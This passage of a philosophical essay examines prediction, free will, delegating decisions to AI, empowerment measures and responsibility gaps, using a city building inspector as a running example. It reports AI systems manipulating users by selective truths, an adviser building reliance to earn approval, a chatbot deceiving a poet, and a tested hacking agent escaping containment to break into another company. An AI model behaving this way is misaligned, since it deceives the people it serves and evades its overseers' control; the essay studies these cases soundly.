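Richard's case is convincing because the radiation overrides his judgement. We can predict the inspector's refusal because we know she has good judgement and acts on it, so the evidence for the forecast also supports giving her credit. What courts do can also be explained in other ways. For example, if a high local crime rate could help convict a man, staying out of trouble would protect him less, and he would have less reason to obey the law. Pundik's dilemma is a serious problem for Lockie's theory,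 but most of us are more confident that ordinary students freely refuse to torture people than we are in any theory that denies it.

### What happens when she hears the forecast

So far the inspector has not known what anyone predicted. Telling her could change what she does, and in one kind of case it makes an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose she is determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone says she will do. If the forecaster announces that she will refuse the bribe, she accepts it, and vice versa. Philosophers argued about this "paradox of predictability" in the 1960s and 1970s.

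Let *P* be the announced forecast and *A* what she does. Her resolution means that *A* = not-*P*, but the forecast is correct only if *A* = *P*. She would make either of the two possible forecasts false, so no forecast satisfies both equations. A faster computer or a better brain scan would not help, because the forecaster may already know exactly how she would respond to each announcement.

Other people's responses do allow a correct announcement:

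| | Told "you will refuse" | Told "you will accept" | Announcement that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | Refuses | Refuses | "You will refuse" |
| Contrary inspector | Accepts | Refuses | Neither |
| Suggestible inspector | Refuses | Accepts | Either |

A sealed forecast avoids the problem because her choice no longer depends on what the forecaster wrote. He can even tell her that she will accept, write "refuse" on a piece of paper, and show it to her after she refuses. Aaronson therefore doesn't find the paradox reassuring. He thinks reliably correct forecasts in sealed envelopes would change our view of ourselves as much as forecasts we heard in advance.

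The paradox shows that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe can predict events successfully. An observer outside the universe could know the forecast, the person's reaction and everything else without disturbing any of it. When a forecaster inside the universe announces his forecast, he adds a new event that may make the forecast wrong. But this limit on prediction is not evidence of free will, because a two-line computer program can also make every forecast announced to it wrong, by printing 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

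The contrary inspector is also a poor model of freedom, because whether she passes the flats depends on what the forecaster said when it ought to depend on the walls. Recent work on the paradox more usefully concludes that people can treat an announced forecast as one more thing to consider. If a friend predicts that you will help a neighbour mend his shed, you have no reason to stay at home just to prove her wrong, but you might have one if you find out that she made the prediction to manipulate you. This ability to go along with a forecast or reject it could exist in a deterministic world, and it is much closer to what we value in the inspector than contrariness is.

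Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, explains why hearing a forecast can't replace making a decision. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she argues that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. When a person deliberates, it is as if she stands over her desires and has to choose between them, even though it may look to an observer as if the strongest one simply wins. Suppose the inspector hears that there is a 97% chance she will refuse. She still has to decide whether the money is a reason to pass the building, and the forecast has no bearing on that. She can't just wait to see what she does, because nothing will happen until she decides.

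This argument shows that, contrary to premise 3, a person can accept a forecast about herself and go on weighing reasons. It doesn't prove that she is free, because a man who doesn't know he is locked in a room can also deliberate about leaving.

Korsgaard also observes that anyone who tells her what she will do has to allow for the effect of telling her, or the forecast will probably be wrong. She admits that the effect can be harmful. Someone who learns that she often gives in to temptation might lose heart and resist less. But she thinks a warning that our self-control is about to fail is far more likely to strengthen it. An inspector who learns that she is most likely to give in when short of money could ask a colleague to join her on her next visit. Whether most people would respond like this is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether the forecast comes with advice.

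### What people think about perfect prediction

The writer Sam Harris has used the idea of a perfect brain scanner to persuade readers that free will is an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether imagining such a scanner makes people doubt free will, as he expects. In their story, a woman called Jill wears a scanner that lets neuroscientists predict her every decision with 100% accuracy before she is aware of it. Most participants still thought that she had free will and was responsible. This changed only when the neuroscientists could also manipulate her decisions. The results were similar when the story emphasised that the mind depends entirely on the brain, and when mind readers replaced the neuroscientists.

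Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report figures for the same kind of story. In it, Jill wears the scanner for a month that includes an election. She sometimes tries to trick the scientists by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. The scientists don't tell her their forecasts, so the paradox of predictability doesn't arise. Of the 122 students whose answers the study used, 91% agreed that she voted for governor of her own free will and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would have no free will if the technology existed, and about the same proportion agreed that people would not truly deserve blame for their bad actions.

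These answers tell us what people think about perfect prediction only if they took the story at its word. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, a reply that first appeared online in 2015, found signs that many did not. They gave the original story to American adults, of whom 102 passed a comprehension check. Of those who read the version with prediction alone, 94% said that Jill chose freely, while everyone who read the version with manipulation said that she didn't. The participants then answered further questions about what she could have done. Rose and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 119 people and a simpler choice, in which Jill presses a button with her left or right hand. Among those who thought that she chose freely despite the prediction, the percentages who answered yes were:

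| | Voting | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Could she have done otherwise after the brain pattern occurred? | 69% | 24% |
| Could she have done otherwise when she became aware of what she was going to do? | 81% | 51% |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 62% |

Rose and colleagues argue that if the scanner is never wrong, the right answer to all of these questions is no. They conclude that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story, and so were not judging a case of perfect prediction.

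Some participants who answered yes may have meant only that Jill would have changed her mind if she had seen a good reason, and that the scanner would then have shown something different. Rose and colleagues anticipated this objection and, in a later experiment, asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. Participants who had read the prediction story tended to agree, with an average rating of 5.23 on a seven-point scale. That is hard to explain if they meant only that Jill would have responded to a good reason.

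However, their button experiment gives some support to Nahmias. About three-quarters of the people who called Jill's choice free also said she could not have used the other hand once the brain pattern had occurred. At least when they answered that question, they accepted the prediction and still thought she was free. But many then said she could have changed her mind, so their views were not fully consistent. It seems safe to conclude that few people regard a correct forecast as an excuse, and that people react very differently to interference. We can't be as sure they would still think this if they fully believed the scanner could not be wrong.

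### How well machines predict choices now

No existing system comes close to Jill's scanner. Aaronson describes an experiment by Soon and colleagues in which brain scans predicted which of two buttons a person would press, four seconds or more in advance, with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that asked people to type the letters G and H in any order and predicted the next letter from patterns in what they had already typed. It was right about 70% of the time without brain data. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows why an accuracy figure means little unless we know how well a simple method would do.

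More recent attempts use large language models, which can predict a person's answers from a description of that person. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained for this purpose. Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose language models. This improvement is relative, so if a general model were right half the time, a 28.4% improvement would raise its accuracy to about 64%. Chiron did especially well with groups. When it simulated social science experiments, its estimates of the size of an experiment's effect were 82% to 94% closer to the truth. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a tool may well be good at predicting how a thousand people will respond on average and much worse at predicting one of them, as with radioactive atoms.

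A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the information it has about the person. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on choices in which people's answers tend to depend on how the options are described. For one problem, the model predicted only 13.6% of participants' choices correctly when given the problem alone. When it also received demographic information and an instruction to answer as a human would, it predicted 43.2% correctly. Newer models may do better, but being able to find the best answer to a problem doesn't automatically make a model able to predict the worse answer that a particular person will give.

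People don't always give the same answer twice, so it is fairer to judge predictions of their answers against their own consistency than against perfect accuracy. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses data that allows this comparison. The 2,058 Americans in its dataset completed 17 experimental tasks, most of them tests of well-known biases in judgement, and later repeated them. Researchers can therefore compare a participant's consistency with the accuracy of a "digital twin", a language model that imitates that participant. In a hypothetical case where people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 75% predicts them nearly as well as their own earlier answers do. The study also measures whether twins reproduce differences between people. A twin that always gave the most common answer could match many answers without reflecting anything specific to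 the individual.

This last problem would be severe for a tool that tried to predict bribery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers make 1,000 offers and inspectors accept 50 of them. A forecaster who always says "she will refuse" is right 95% of the time but never identifies a corrupt inspector. Suppose a tool correctly flags 40 of the 50 acceptances but also flags 57 of the 950 refusals. It is far more useful, although it is right only 93.3% of the time. But 57 of the 97 inspectors it flags would have refused the money, so a city that treated a flag as proof that an inspector would take a bribe would be wrong about more than half of them.

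## When another agent steers the outcome

A city that can predict bribery might use the forecasts to make sure that weak buildings fail inspection whatever its inspectors decide. An inspector could still weigh the reasons and refuse the money, but her refusal would no longer be what stopped a weak building from passing. Philosophers say that an outcome counterfactually depends on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. According to premise 4, delegation can remove this dependence between people's choices and what happens.

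### The $250 gift

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), an extremely powerful AI foresees that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and you earn the rest. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself, but the AI would have given you the whole million if it had foreseen that you would do nothing.

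Two other ways of helping make the difference clear. Assume that you earn nothing if you idle.

| The AI's policy | You work | You idle | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Give you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

The flat gift of $1,000,000 is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but every dollar you earn still leaves you a dollar richer. Someone who works hard gets exactly $250 under both the top-up and the small flat gift, so she can't tell from her own experience which policy the AI is following.

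Yudkowsky presents the case as a dialogue between a defender of the top-up and an objector. The defender finds it odd to accept $250 from one AI and resent it from another just because they chose the same gift using different algorithms. A reader commenting under the essay answers this better than the objector does, by pointing out that the algorithm matters only because it determines what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This also explains a twist in the dialogue, in which the AI gives you $1,000,000 because its goal is for you to have exactly $1,999,750. That AI would have given you more if you had earned less, so your work again adds nothing to your total.

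Another reader rightly points out that a great deal still depends on you, including whether you build a career or live idly on a fortune. The AI has fixed only the total amount of money, and how much you have lost depends on whether you were working for the money.

The objector admits that it wouldn't matter who cured cancer, as long as somebody did, but he wants to steer his own life. The inspector's refusal to pass the flats is more like curing cancer. She fails them so that nobody will die in them, so she ought to be relieved if she learns that the city would have blocked a pass anyway. Wanting the residents' lives to depend on her honesty would be as strange as a lifeguard hoping that no other lifeguard was on duty. She has a much stronger claim to determine the outcome when the decision is about her own career, marriage or savings.

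### Newcomb's problem

The defender of the top-up also argues that your work makes a difference. The AI hands you $250 and leaves, so if you had then stopped working, you would have had only $250. The objector replies that an AI this good at forecasting would have foreseen this and given you a million dollars. He explains that he reads the counterfactual this way because he takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

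In that problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, but nothing if she expected you to take both. If she is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, which seems a good reason to take only the closed box. But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

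People who take both boxes hold the predictor's past action fixed when they ask what would happen if they chose differently. The defender holds the $250 fixed in the same way. People who take one box let the prediction vary with the choice, as the objector does when he says idling would have brought him a million.

They disagree only about what would have happened if you had changed your mind after the AI paid. If the AI waited until the end of your career and then made up any shortfall, both would have to agree that your work didn't affect the total. Even when the gift comes early, someone who takes both boxes can accept that what you did before the forecast could have changed its size. If you had become idle at twenty, for example, the AI would have noticed and adjusted the amount.

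A city could create the same puzzle. Suppose a tool predicts each morning which inspectors would take a bribe, and the office sends those inspectors only to sound buildings. An honest inspector is sent to unsound flats and fails them. If we hold that day's assignments fixed, the flats would have passed had she taken a bribe. If we let the assignments vary with the tool's prediction, the office would have sent a colleague instead, and the flats would still have failed. Standby intervention is simpler because it comes after her choice. If a mechanism would cancel any pass she signed, the result doesn't depend on her, whatever we think about Newcomb's problem.

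### Rules that people can use

Yudkowsky models his own solution on the courts. Judges follow precedent even when a fresh decision might be better, because people can make contracts and plans only if they know how the courts will rule. He suggests that a powerful AI could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. People could learn these rules and use them for their own purposes, as they do with gravity, which doesn't adjust itself to individuals. He doesn't claim that this is the best way to help, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

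One reader of the essay compares this to unemployment benefit. He would much rather receive a fixed weekly sum under published conditions than have an official decide what amount would be good for him. The fixed sum may suit him less well, but he can plan around it.

This solution is awkward for premise 4, because it implies that full handover can give some people more control. If a system applies a published standard for walls, a developer knows he can pass by building thicker ones. He has less control when the decision depends on an inspector's mood or debts. He would lose control if the system instead aimed at a target, such as 5,000 new homes a year, and kept changing its standards to offset whatever developers did, because thicker walls would no longer reliably get him a pass.

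Stable rules also have drawbacks. They will sometimes fail someone whom a helper watching that case would have saved, and rules that cover more cases are harder to understand. Yudkowsky himself complains that nobody can know all the laws of a modern state. When a reader worried that an AI's improved rules might be just as baffling, he answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them.

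### Measuring control in bits

Control over an outcome comes in degrees, and AI researchers have a way to measure it. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state and *p*(*a*) is the probability of taking action *a*. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is how much learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state.

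Suppose an inspector passes half of all buildings and the office always carries out her decision. An observer who doesn't know what she decided has one bit of uncertainty about the result, as with a fair coin. Learning her decision removes all of it, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Now suppose that the clerks record the opposite of her decision one time in ten. Learning her decision leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

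of uncertainty, so her empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If a system corrects every unsafe pass, weak flats fail whatever she decides, and her empowerment over them is 0. A mechanism that catches only half of unsafe passes would leave her about 0.32 bits.

The formula takes the maximum because some actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks at random, its actions carry less than a tenth of a bit, because it almost never picks the one that differs. The maximum is 1 bit, which correctly reflects the agent's two distinct choices.

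The maximum also makes empowerment a measure of what someone *could* do. An inspector who would never pass weak flats makes the same decision about all of them, so those decisions carry no information. She still has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a corrupt colleague, so being predictable has not reduced her control.

People can be wrong about how much control they have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the world works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on what the agent believes about it. If you don't know about the top-up in Yudkowsky's story, you have plenty of subjective empowerment over your final wealth but no objective empowerment. His objector wants objective empowerment, because he wants to actually steer his life.

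### Training assistants to leave choices open

Developers can train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment without telling it what the person wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did this for an assistant that suggests computer code. They cut each of a set of existing programs at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the text that followed was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch that was still predictable and stop there. They wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and leave the real decisions to the programmer.

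Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. In separate tests with a simulated programmer, this kind of training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a more conventional kind. All the problems came from programming competitions, where the goal is clear from the start.

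These results show that an assistant can be more useful when it stops early, but not that people had more control over their programs. We shouldn't infer that they did from the fact that they liked the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

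Ellis and colleagues also use a simplified measure called effective empowerment, which leaves out the maximum and counts only the information in what the person tends to do. This makes sense for routine code, but applying it to moral decisions would be a mistake. A thoroughly honest inspector's refusal is as predictable as a line of routine code, so an assistant trained this way would learn to make the decision for her.

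### Choices that don't matter, and choices that hurt others

Empowerment measures how many distinguishable results a person can bring about, whether or not anyone cares about them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven switches and three steps. One assistant lets a person flip the switches but blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or none, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Another assistant freezes the switches but lets the person reach any of the goals. This gives only 3.70 bits, although only this assistant is of any use. Similarly, a city building inspector who could choose the layout, typeface and filing code of every report would have high empowerment, even if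 a system made the important decision of which buildings passed.

A system that always reversed the inspector's decision would also leave her with a full bit, because her decision would still determine the result. If she knew about the reversal, she could get the result she wanted by entering the opposite. If she didn't, every weak building she failed would pass.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids both problems by defining a person's power as how well they could achieve a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. Heitzig and Potham prove, for simple cases, that a system designed to increase this power would limit the number of options it offered, since people make mistakes when they have too many, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. It would also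 make binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. That supports Yudkowsky's case for stable rules. But the same system might deceive people about each other if the truth would make it harder for them to cooperate.

Empowerment also counts the power to harm others. A mechanism that blocks unsafe passes lowers the inspector's empowerment by one bit, and her score doesn't reflect how many lives it saves. Empowering one person can also harm others even if that person means no harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant moved boxes in a small simulated grid to increase one user's empowerment. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. In some runs it stayed on the square the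 bystander was trying to reach. When the researchers trained the assistant to help both people equally, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but the user achieved fewer goals.

Someone who cares only about people's power therefore has to decide how to add it up. Heitzig and Potham give much more weight to people who have little. In a simple version of their formula, a person with *I* bits of power adds 2^(−*I*) to a total that the system tries to keep low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspector and each resident have 10 bits. Blocking the inspector's unsafe pass takes one bit from her and adds about 0.001 to the total. A resident who dies loses all 10 bits and adds about 0.999. If the chance of a collapse is 2%, the expected addition for each resident is about 20 times the inspector's. On these assumptions, a concern for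 human control supports blocking the pass.

### Changing what people want

An agent can also steer an outcome by influencing what a person chooses. Suppose a system persuades the inspector to want whatever it would have done anyway. The office still carries out every decision she makes, so she keeps her full bit of empowerment.

For this reason, advice is less innocent than it first seemed. Because an inspector can ignore a warning about weak walls, premise 4 appeared not to apply to it. But Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, points out that being free to ignore advice is a feature of a single exchange, whereas people often rely more on an adviser over time. In his model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Each message can raise ε, which also falls gradually if the adviser stops encouraging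 reliance:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and no fading, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice about 65% of the time after ten messages. An adviser that earns rewards for approval may therefore do best by first making the person more reliant on it. In one of Oberman's examples, this strategy earns the adviser more reward in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive.

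Oberman measures a person's power by what she can still secure whatever the adviser says, which fits Pettit's idea that someone can be unfree because of power that nobody uses. Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose their agency through such changes even when a system does what they intend. A system tasked with satisfying people's intentions can succeed by giving them intentions that are easier to satisfy. In their simulations, an AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Simulated people may be easier to sway than real ones, but small influences in the same direction can add up.

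Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), doubts that there is a useful definition of when influence becomes manipulation. Comparing what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing might count telling her an important truth as manipulation. Requiring the AI not to care what she ends up believing would rule out what a good teacher does, since a good teacher cares whether her pupils understand. Byrnes thinks people call the same kind of influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it. He traces the confusion to an intuition that a free choice has no causes. That intuition becomes harder to hold the better a system can predict how someone will respond to each thing it might say.

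Byrnes is probably right about the intuition, but the argument doesn't need it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a choice can have causes and still be the person's own if it comes from a process of hers that responds to reasons. This suggests testing an adviser by asking what it would have said if the facts had been different. An honest adviser tells the inspector that the walls are weak because they are, and would have called them sound if they had been. A manipulative system starts from the decision it is trying to produce and finds a message that will produce it, so the inspector makes the same decision whether the walls are weak or sound. A teacher passes this test even though she cares what her pupils believe, because what she wants them to believe depends on what is true.

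A system that predicts people well could manipulate the inspector without telling her anything false. If its goal was for the flats to pass, it might mention the developer's 200 employees late on a Friday, when it predicted she would be tired and sympathetic, and never bring up the walls. We can still detect this in principle, because the state of the walls made no difference to what it told her. Unfortunately, the test is much harder to apply to the decisions people have the best claim to steer, such as whether to have children or change careers, because it is often unclear what facts would make the advice right.

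Ji (2026) examines such choices in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrowing the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. She used it for facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision in full awareness of the life one is giving up, in contrast to drifting into a future through habit or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look and feel like opting. For example, a system ranks some careers, presents one as realistic and offers the next step, and the person accepts. They had options and nobody forced them, but they never examined why this future seemed the sensible one.

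Ji gives the example of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. Ji also describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler work that graduates used to start with. The guard was deceived, but the student may only have made a reasonable bet on an uncertain job market. If the student's choice is an illusion, so are many choices made on the advice of parents and teachers, who also decide which futures to mention.

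Ji's idea is more useful when applied to how a system presents a choice, because its designers can change that. A careers tool that shows a single recommended path makes it easy for the student to drift, but she has something to disagree with if the tool shows which assumptions put computer science at the top and how the ranking changes when she alters them.

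## Who is responsible when a delegated decision does harm

Suppose the city has replaced its inspector with an automated system, which passes a block of flats that collapses in its second winter, killing nine people. Nobody took a bribe. The system was trained on thousands of old inspection records, but few of them involved walls like these, and it underestimated the danger. A vendor built the system, the head of the buildings department bought it, and an official signed the pass along with 59 others that day. The families want to know who is responsible, but they do not know whom to ask first, as they would have if the inspector had passed the building.

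### No control, no responsibility

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that the answer may be nobody. His argument has two premises.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. When a machine changes its own rules as it operates, nobody has enough control over what it does.

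Therefore, nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

With ordinary products, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual or common knowledge. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers itself by comparing the ground ahead with terrain it has already crossed, and that falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle recorded after landing.

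Matthias argues that having a person check every decision can defeat the purpose of delegating it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check its diagnoses, nobody would need the system. He also thinks that we can't realistically give such machines up and that the responsibility gap will therefore widen.

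Many current systems don't fit his second premise exactly, because their makers stop training them before customers use them. A city could insist on a fixed version and test it on old cases. The city still couldn't foresee what the system would do with every unusual wall, but it would know roughly how often to expect mistakes. Matthias says that we can't work out who is responsible for a faulty lift from knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly. His argument seems hasty. We hold someone who fires a gun into a crowd responsible because she knew the odds, even though she couldn't predict whom she would hit.

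In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

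The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But Sparrow thinks that if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice.

Sparrow argues that we can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it, and that this requires it to be able to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put a different person at risk. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that current systems cannot be responsible because an optimising system puts every consideration on one scale, so it can weigh heavily against an act but never treat it as forbidden. Sarma presents this as a formal proof, but it depends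 on a demanding definition of an agent that many philosophers would dispute.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. His comparison with parents is weak, because parents stop answering for their grown children when the children can answer for themselves, which the aircraft can't do. He also compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. That comparison seems to count against him, since most of us would readily blame a commander for what the children he recruited did.

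### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several problems. They distinguish four things that can go missing, which we can apply to the collapsed flats:

| Gap | What is missing | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the error |
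| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to others | The official who signed can't say why the building passed |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can justify their decisions to citizens | The vendor keeps the model secret, so the council can't explain it |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The engineers cared about accuracy and assumed the city would look after safety |

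If engineers later work out exactly how a city's system made an error, the affected families will have an explanation, but it won't follow that anyone could have foreseen the error and is to blame.

These gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and nobody contributed enough to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Software makes it worse in public offices by moving much of the discretion from case officers, who met the citizens they made decisions about, to programmers who translate the law into code and analysts who choose the data, often at a private company. In the city, someone still judged what counts as a weak wall, as the inspector used to, but did so in advance, for every building at once, where the residents couldn't see it.

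### Going back to the decision to deploy

A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it hits someone, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. We can often blame people for choosing to delegate a decision in the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the civilians it kills, and that a car company's manager can be to blame for knowingly putting a vehicle on the road that nobody could adequately predict.

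*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent "went rogue", because it was still pursuing its task and the phrase draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

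This reply shows that Matthias asks for the wrong kind of control. People can be responsible for a harm without controlling the event that caused it, provided they were at fault earlier. But the reply doesn't help when nobody was at fault earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors wrongly pass four dangerous buildings in every 10,000 and the system wrongly passes one. The head of the department tested the system thoroughly and bought it because it made fewer of these errors. She is responsible for accepting the remaining risk, but if a building the system wrongly passed collapses, it is hard to see why she deserves blame for the collapse.

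The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this result. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that we tolerate this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what proper care means for bridges, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry about letting engineers decide what it means. Courts in medical cases have moved away from relying only on doctors to say what counts as reasonable treatment, partly because a profession can be biased in its own favour.

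Johannes Himmelreich challenges Matthias's other premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, so being in command can make them responsible for that harm. A general can control an attack without pulling each soldier's trigger. The people who set a system's objective can have similar control. If a system approves weak buildings because the city scored delays at −30 instead of −5, whoever chose −30 bears much of the responsibility.

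But the objective may have been sensible. In the case of the collapsed flats, the error was in a probability the system had learned, and the head of the department could have prevented the pass only by checking the building another way or by not using the system. Nobody chose to take a large risk with this building, although she did control whether the city took a small risk with all of its buildings.

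Daniel Tigard holds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices are flexible enough to include new technologies. Even if nobody deserves blame, someone may still owe an explanation, and people can correct a faulty machine or take it out of service. DeBardeleben's distinction between accountability and engineering applies here. A reprimand matters to an official because it can affect her future, and she knows this before she acts. An update changes the machine, but the machine had no concern for its future when it passed the flats. The families might be glad that the city withdrew the system and still not feel that anyone had answered to them.

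### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is too much responsibility rather than a gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Shoemaker's account implies that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement, but Kiener argues that he is. We would think the driver callous if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

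Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict" answerability because it doesn't require fault. Someone who is answerable in this sense may owe only a short answer, such as "I did my best, but I failed".

Many people meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes misclassifies a gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because adding more people doesn't divide answerability into smaller shares. He makes an exception for someone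 whose faulty backup system would have caused the same crash but never ran, because that person, like Frankfurt's Black, did not bring about what happened.

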